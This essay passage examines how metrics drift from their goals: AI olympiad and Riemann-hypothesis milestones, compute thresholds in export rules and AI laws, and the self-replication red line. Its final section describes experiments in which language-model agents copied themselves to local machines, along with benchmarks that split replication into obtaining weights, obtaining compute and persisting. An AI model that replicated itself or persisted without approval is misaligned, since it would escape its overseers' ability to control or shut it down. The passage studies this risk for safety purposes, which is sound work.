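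As in the contest the former medalist had described, five of the 2025 problems could be solved by methodical work and the sixth needed invention. According to Epoch AI, the real advance was in reliability. The models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs, with no computer program checking their work.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote solved all six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). A system from Huawei did the same, according to AFP's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

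### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

After the 2025 results, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that olympiad problems have known answers and take hours, while research problems can take years. He thought that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not yet on the horizon. "AI solves an open problem" looks like a safer milestone than a medal, because there is no answer key to leak and no exam that may be easier in some years, though someone has to establish that the problem is open.

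Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists them and their status. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers, and "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

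Weil deleted the post. The researchers who did the searching had described it more accurately, as finding solutions to problems that the site listed as open, but others took "listed as open" to mean "unsolved". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature and argued that finding them was still valuable. It was useful, since some of the papers were obscure or used different terminology and Bloom could now correct his list, but searching the literature is a different ability from proving something new.

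This was mainly a mistake in adjudication, since nobody had designed a system to exploit the website. But it shows how a milestone worded as "solve a problem on the list of open Erdős problems" could be met in letter with a good search engine. Checking that a proof is correct, even by computer, wouldn't show whether it is new. Somebody who knows the field has to look for earlier work, and if the problem has had little attention, finding none is weaker evidence that the proof is new.

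### The Riemann hypothesis

The same can't be said of the problems AI has solved since. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, sixteen months after Litt's remark. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate.

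The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid. The doubts about the earlier milestones don't apply here, because a solution to mathematics' most famous problem can't have gone unnoticed in an old paper, and the proof was checked by programs rather than by a friendly grader who might overlook a gap.

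How to divide the credit remains an open question. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result therefore shows what a leading model can do with an expert, but is weaker evidence of what it could do alone. Either way, less than three years after AlphaGeometry, AI can help solve the hardest open problems.

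### The Fields medalists' objection

On September 11, 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, which they say harms mathematics.

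The Chinese news report *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026) explains the Fields medalists' reasoning. They see solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the main goal, which is understanding. Famous problems serve as landmarks because solving one has usually required a new method or concept. Other mathematicians then explain and simplify the work until students can learn it. The medalists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster will destroy the conditions in which ideas develop. They also say that companies have rushed out some solutions without properly crediting earlier work, and they worry about students, who become researchers by struggling with problems themselves.

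This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline. Solving and understanding went together as long as people had to understand a problem to solve it. The Riemann proof, ten weeks later, separated the two almost completely. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly don't know why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and ended up with more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

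More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but Gowers, himself a Fields medalist, published his reasons for not signing. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would seem less convincing over time. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for understanding, and even for valid proof, have changed many times. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. It may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

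Nguyen's precedent is a good one, but mathematicians wrote the classification proof, so at least somebody had understood each part of it, whereas much of the Riemann proof may have had no human reader at all. People can find out whether they can extract its ideas by trying. The medalists' argument also doesn't make the proof a false alarm about AI, since the models can solve hard problems. But if the target is adding to what people understand, a solved problem is now weak evidence, and a better test would be whether mathematicians can use the new ideas in their own work.

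## Computing-power thresholds in law

Companies usually want to stay below legal thresholds, because crossing one brings obligations or closes a market, whereas people who build systems for prizes and olympiads want to meet the criteria. A threshold can burden a harmless product or leave a dangerous one unregulated, sometimes because its maker designed it to stay under the limit. Governments have made both errors with computing-power thresholds, which they have applied to exported computers since the last century and to AI models since 2023.

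### When a desktop computer counted as a supercomputer

The United States restricts exports of fast computers because foreign armed forces could use them, for example to design weapons. In the 1990s its criterion was "composite theoretical performance", expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula used each processor's theoretical peak rate, so nobody had to run the computer to calculate its score. It gave operations on shorter numbers less weight and combined the processors into one score. The weight was 1/3 + (length in bits ÷ 96), so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds. A processor capable of 3 billion 32-bit operations per second would score about 2,000 MTOPS.

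That was the general control level when Apple launched the Power Mac G4 in 1999. Its processor could apply one instruction to several numbers at once, which helped with editing images and video. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* gives a speed of 0.8 to 3.2 billion operations per second for the slowest model. At the top of that range, the formula gives about 2,100 MTOPS if the operations are 32-bit. The G4, a computer for graphic designers, was therefore legally a supercomputer, and Apple could not sell it freely in about 50 countries. Apple made a television commercial in which tanks encircled the computer. The commercial ended by calling PCs with Pentium processors "harmless", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*.

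The restriction was probably narrower than the commercial implied. According to Tom's Hardware, it ended in January 2000, when the limit rose to "6.5 GFLOPS". This looks like the 6,500 MTOPS limit for military buyers in "Tier 3" countries, which included Russia and China, given in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Civilian buyers in those countries already had a limit of 7,000 MTOPS before the bureau raised it in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), so most could probably have bought a G4 without an individual license.

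Officials had raised the limits before and continued to raise them. The Federal Register (1994) records an early change to the legal definition of a supercomputer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) describes one of the largest increases.

| Date | Change in MTOPS | What the limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | raised from 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
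| 1998 | 260 to 2,000 | general control level |
| August 1999 | 7,000 to 12,300 | civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| March 2000 | 12,300 to 20,000 | civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | raised to 28,000 | countries such as Russia and China |
| December 2003 | 28,000 to 190,000 | general control level |

The general control level rose about 730-fold in less than six years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in its report on the August 2000 increase that rapid technical advances had increased concern about whether the controls still worked. Officials repeatedly overlooked a clause about license reviews, which still used a figure of 500 MTOPS after the general level had passed it. One category still began at 6 MTOPS in 2006, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 processor from 1985.

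Both details come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that abolished the measure. Raising the limit had not been enough, because MTOPS also ranked computers badly. Cheap processors had become able to do many short operations for sound and video, and counting these overstated their scientific computing ability by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated clusters of ordinary processors as highly as specialized "vector" supercomputers, although the vector machines mattered much more for national security. Chinese institutions had already built clusters of ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, so an export license could do little to stop them.

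The replacement counts only 64-bit floating-point operations and multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at a raw speed of about 0.83 trillion and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose these weights after comparing how the two types performed on real applications, and the weights brought the criterion closer to the target capability. They could have done this years earlier, because people had been suggesting alternatives since 1999.

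### Chips built to fit under a limit

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips for training AI. The rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100 met both. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992.

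Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the A100's full computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold a similar version of its next chip as the H800. Slow links can delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can reduce the delay by having chips compute while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2024, and V3 was competitive with the leading American models of the time.

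In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on links, which put both chips over the limit. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to stop sellers from evading the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit. But the H20's memory was faster than the unrestricted H100's, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model generates text. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant such licenses.

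The 2022 US export rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect speed, so Nvidia avoided the restriction by reducing interconnect speed, which was easier to change. Nvidia broke no rule, but this is an adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Earlier limits, set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), went out of date over several years, but a company can get around a published threshold in a month if doing so gives it access to a large market.

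### Counting the operations in a training run

A limit on chips concerns how fast a machine can work. The newer AI laws look at training compute, which is a total and doesn't depend on speed. Developers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of its training text. For each token, the model multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

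Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15.6 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in other laws. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold.

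If a modern chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in training, 100,000 such chips would take 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

### The triggers and their duties

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the United States. Companies that planned to train a model above it had to tell the government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>. The order also covered computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

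The EU's AI Act creates a rebuttable presumption that a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it does not pose such a risk. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. Its guidelines use a separate figure, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

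California's SB 53 uses computing power to define a "frontier model", with no presumption for a developer to rebut. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers broadly trained, general models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes its own capability thresholds, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

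New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one in March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the amended bill has the same compute and revenue figures as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

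The table shows where each law stands in December 2026.

| Law | Compute line (FLOP) | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological data | none | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | developer can rebut, and Commission can designate | duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | in force since January 2026 |
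| South Korea's AI Framework Act | 10<sup>26</sup>, set by decree | further criteria on technology and risk | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million revenue for the fuller duties | takes effect January 1, 2027 |

South Korea's law requires companies above its threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it for safety incidents. The government promised at least a year without fines. In New York, large developers must register by the day the state's law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a third American state, Illinois, has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the Illinois law as the first of the three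 to require outside audits. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently meet the states' revenue and compute thresholds.

### Crossing a line by spending

Compute is an input to a model, so a developer can cross a compute threshold by buying enough of it. Biology models did this early. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Chinese researchers presented in 2023, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, six times the American threshold for biological data. The American company EvolutionaryScale used about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024.

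The biological threshold was presumably meant to catch models that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The number of training operations is a poor guide to that ability, which depends on the sequences in the training data. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, after the order's revocation, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on such viruses as a result. Adding those genomes would have made the model much more dangerous while barely changing the operation count. A smaller model trained only on dangerous viruses could have stayed under the threshold.

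The price of 10<sup>26</sup> operations also falls as chips improve, so companies far behind the leaders will be able to afford them. New York's December 2025 definition partly guarded against this by requiring a model's compute to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The amended law dropped the cost condition and instead uses developers' revenue to limit which of them have the heavier duties.

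### Capable models below the line

Missing a highly capable model is more serious than flagging a less capable one, since these laws exist to make the most capable models visible. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to a Chinese account of the disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had usually overestimated the number of operations.

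*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The state laws count that stage too, so if the figure had covered only the first stage of training, the models could still have been over the legal threshold. A commenter on the same post points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic has not said which models are above that level.

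A single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the duties apply to particular models. A developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new *frontier model*, and must report incidents that involve one. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving other models. Under this wording, Anthropic could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations that leads the field in some respect, and release it without having to publish a transparency report or report incidents. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, but the law was meant to end dependence on companies' goodwill.

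The models ended up below the computing-power threshold because their developers found better ways to train them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its training runs small to avoid regulation, as Nvidia did when it slowed the links between its chips. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold since June 2026.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means that better methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure it. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

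C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Within families of Meta's Llama models that differ in size but share a training recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about 6.

This number is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave such different values of k that the estimate ranges from no reduction to fiftyfold a year. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, their central estimate was ninefold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, so one yearly rate may not hold at every scale.

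Even so, the falling number of operations needed to match a given model is a problem for lawmakers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The table shows how many operations a developer would need fifteen months later, at the end of 2026, to match a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> when the law was enacted.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after 15 months | Time for a tenfold fall |
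|---|---|---|
| none | 10<sup>26</sup> | never |
| sixfold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 months |
| ninefold | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 months |
| fiftyfold | 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 months |

At the central estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by almost exactly a factor of ten since the law started. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> would therefore roughly restore the original level of ability. If the computing power needed keeps falling at the same rate, the new threshold would be too high by a factor of ten by early 2028.

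In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and described its performance as similar to that of the 405B model it had released five months earlier. Training the smaller model, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Two models that Meta considered roughly equal were therefore on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Part of the gain came from training the smaller model on examples that other models had written.

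Such training creates another gap in the laws. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, so the small model benefits from the large one's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because their own operation counts understate the compute behind them. New York's original definition covered some models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended definition has no such clause. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts compute spent generating artificial training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. A developer that wanted to stay under 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California could therefore try moving work from training into data preparation, although a court might not accept this.

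Compute still matters to AI companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The $140 million run in the earlier example would cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest goes to serving customers, producing data and running the experiments that lead to better methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, even without limiting the speed of its research.

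### Why lawmakers chose compute anyway

A regulator can use a compute threshold to begin oversight before a model exists, whereas a test of ability cannot be run until there is a model to test. Developers must reserve chips and plan the size of the model and its data before training, so they already know roughly how many operations the run will take. The count also doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark or on how hard the testers tried, and a model cannot lower it by performing badly on purpose. An outsider can check it roughly against the number of chips and the length of the run.

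Defenders can also reply that compute was meant only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The design of the laws mostly supports them. Crossing the EU's threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, and the Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when algorithms improve. In California the duties are mainly to publish and report, so a false alarm means some paperwork for the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The legislature wrote that models behind the frontier might someday pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

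This defense works well against the complaint about spending, because if the filter stops some harmless models, the next stage of review will release them. It works much less well for the Claude models, because no one examines a model further once the filter lets it through. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a capable model with a low operation count. California and New York have no equivalent power, so their filter has to catch every model that matters.

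Planners who rely on compute for more than screening also face a danger. backslashN notes that many proposals for international agreements assume that monitoring large clusters would reveal any dangerous training run. If frontier models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the number keeps falling, unmonitored clusters may eventually be large enough to train them.

### A lower line or a different measure

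Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed models but produce more false alarms. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, began circulating in Congress. The investor David Sacks objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. He has a point that it would cover more companies over time, since the progress that carries leading models below a threshold also makes it cheaper for startups to exceed it. But a revenue condition like California's would spare startups the heavier duties. Some safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

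In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Unlike an operation count, loss reflects improvements in methods and data, so algorithmic progress in that first stage would not let a model avoid the limit.

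Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to a limit based on loss alone. According to 机器之心, his figures show OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 with almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, their scores rise from 127 to 142.5 to 149, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The state laws' operation count handles this better because it includes reinforcement learning.

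Loss would also be easy to manipulate. A developer could change the end of pretraining to make the loss look worse without making the finished product worse. Evading a compute limit is harder because the developer must forgo the operations or perform them elsewhere. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score without doing the intended task. He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's abilities.

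SB 53 gives California's Department of Technology until January 1, 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and requires a new review every year. The department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favor an operation count over a capability index. If the department keeps the operation count and the central estimate of algorithmic progress is right, it will have to recommend dividing the threshold by about six at every annual review to keep covering models of the same capability.

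## The self-replication red line

Compute thresholds include a number, but other limits on AI only name something no system should do or be able to do. Researchers and governments call these limits *red lines*. One of the best known is that AI systems must not copy themselves. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two freely downloadable language models had already crossed it. Critics mostly accepted that the copies had been made, but doubted that the red line was meant to cover something so modest.

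### How copying became a red line

An early version of this red line is Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). It calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or replicate themselves "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity", but does not forbid such systems. The concern was evidently runaway growth, since a single extra copy would not fit the description.

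Seven years later, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, and the signatories of their statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prohibits any AI that can copy itself, improve itself or build new systems at least as capable "without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories gave loss of control as one of the dangers. If copies spread to many computers and keep running, nobody may be able to recall them.

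Fudan University's page *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication* quotes a similar rule that Russell proposed for UNESCO that year. His rule prohibits a system from trying to replicate itself onto other machines, and he thought it "relatively easy to define and check for", at least in simple cases. The page also quotes a statement by ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, and World Economic Forum (2025) lists "unauthorized self-replication" among its examples of red lines. Though similarly worded, these versions differ on whether they prohibit a system from copying itself on the machine where it already runs when a researcher has told it to.

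| Version | What it covers | Does a copy made on request, on the same machine, count? |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | replication that could lead to rapid growth | only if it could lead to such growth |
| Beijing statement, 2024 | ability to copy without human approval and assistance | arguable |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | replication and adaptation without approval or permission | probably not |
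| Russell, 2024 | attempts to replicate onto other machines | no |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | unauthorized self-replication | no |

### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested self-replication with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Each model ran inside a harness that let it operate a computer and prompted it to plan several steps ahead. The researchers told each system to replicate itself "on the local device" and then left it alone. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate running copy that could do everything the original could. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten, and neither refused in any trial.

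The team chose open models because a copy must be able to run independently, and a copy of a system built on OpenAI's o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers. In some trials, the Llama system put a dummy in place of the copy's language model, and the requirement for a working copy meant that these trials counted as failures.

In March 2025 the team published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which covered 32 systems, each built on a different model. This time each system had to copy itself into a separate virtual machine on the same physical server. The researchers provided the virtual machine and its login details. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the two best succeeded in 70% of trials. A system whose model had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to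 run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

### File copying with help?

Critics called the task routine computer administration. The systems had command-line access, a folder containing all their own files, and ready-made programs for starting them. Language models were already good at this sort of work.

Pan and colleagues reply that replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", because the copy has to run as a service that accepts new instructions, and the system has to work out for itself how to achieve that. Their results partly support them. If the task had been trivial, nearly all 32 systems would have passed, but 21 never did. Systems whose models scored higher on a broad benchmark also tended to succeed more often, with a correlation of 0.69. The trials therefore measured skill at a computing task of moderate length, but the red line is about something more alarming.

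Another objection is that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without any intelligence. Copying alone is therefore neither new nor a sign of advanced AI, and a short script written by a person could have passed the Fudan test every time. But a virus can only do what its author wrote into it, so it usually stops spreading once people fix the flaw it relies on. An AI system that could find another way to spread would be a different kind of threat. The Fudan trials did not test for this, since the AI systems faced no defenses.

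The small number of trials is a weaker objection. With ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the Llama system's success rate runs from about 19% to 81%, and for the Qwen system's from about 56% to nearly 100%. These rates are too rough to rank the systems by. But the Beijing statement concerns what a system is *able* to do, and a single working copy establishes that, because a system doesn't produce one by accident. If anything, ten trials are likely to miss some capable systems. A system that succeeds 10% of the time has a 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, chance of failing all ten trials, so more than 11 systems could be capable.

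### Was the test the same as the companies'?

The Fudan team's main defense is that it followed the method of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both companies rank self-replication among the gravest risks in their safety policies, and both had reported that their own models could not self-replicate. The team took those reports to mean that the companies had failed to bring out what their models could do.

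That could be right, but the methods were not quite the same. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they improved the harness, and on Fudan University's page they credit their success to a "novel capability elicitation technique". The tasks also differed. DeepMind's tests used a commercial cloud service, while the Fudan team imitated one on its own network for ethical reasons. On the other hand, OpenAI and DeepMind had their models install a smaller open model, whereas the Fudan systems had to reproduce themselves, which Pan and colleagues consider more serious.

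The two models in the 2024 study ranked on average more than ten places below o1 and Gemini on a well-known coding benchmark. The weaker models passed a self-replication test and the stronger ones failed one, most likely because the two tests were different.

The companies had also graded more strictly. OpenAI's staff read the runs in which its model o3-mini had passed, found major parts of each task "silently incomplete", and did not count the passes as evidence of a dangerous ability. Someone who looked only at the automatic score might have announced that the red line had been crossed several weeks before the second Fudan study did.

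### Whether the line as written was crossed

The authors also argue that the systems did what the red line prohibits. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, agreed and called this red line "one of the few that was relatively clear".

The Beijing statement refers to copying "without explicit human approval and assistance", which is ambiguous. In the Fudan trials, people asked for the copy, which surely counts as approval, but they gave no help once a trial had begun. If a system needs both approval and assistance to stay within the rule, these systems broke it. If a system breaks the rule only when both are missing, they stayed within it, although a system that can copy itself on request can presumably also do so unasked. It is also unclear whether a harness counts as assistance. On balance, the literal reading favors the Fudan paper, so it is fair to say that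 the systems met the Beijing criterion in letter.

Fudan University's page quotes the Asilomar principle without the words about rapidly increasing quality or quantity, which makes it appear to cover any replication. Two systems on one isolated machine fall far outside the full principle.

Most of the dispute comes down to four questions that the Beijing statement leaves open:

- **Copy to where?** In the main 2024 trials the copy stayed on the same computer. The team reports that an earlier trial across two linked computers also worked, but both belonged to the laboratory.
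- **With whose resources?** The researchers supplied the hardware, the files and the access. A system on the loose would have to obtain all of these. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had by 2023 adopted a broader concept, "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes acquiring resources.
- **Against what resistance?** Nobody tried to stop the systems. The 2025 study defines replication as copying onto a device that the system "has access to", which leaves breaking in out of the definition.
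- **For how long?** In 2025 a copy counted if it was running and answered a greeting from the tester.

The last two matter most for the danger the scientists had in mind. Suppose that each copy makes R further copies, on average, before someone removes it. If R is 1.5, one copy leads to about 58 in the tenth generation. If R is 0.8, a hundred copies shrink to about 11 by then, and the population eventually dies out. Whether a population of copies escapes control depends mostly on whether R is above 1, and R depends on how hard it is to find new machines and how long each copy lasts. The Fudan trials provide almost no evidence about either, so the December 2024 announcement was a false alarm about the target capability.

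The Beijing scientists partly foresaw the problem and called for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a serious risk of crossing them. According to the Fudan team, a model released in June 2024, three months after the meeting, could already replicate itself. Nobody had settled on a test by then, so the first team to claim that a model had crossed the line also chose the criteria for crossing it.

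### Splitting the ability into parts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench (2025), a benchmark of 20 evaluations. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights (the parameters that have to be copied), obtaining computing power, replicating onto that computing power, and persisting there. It therefore addresses most of the open questions separately, rather than testing whether a model "can self-replicate". The Fudan researchers gave their systems the weights and the computing power, and the systems showed some ability at the third part and hardly any at the fourth.

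According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to replicate and persist. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had seen no evidence that any model tried to replicate without being told to.

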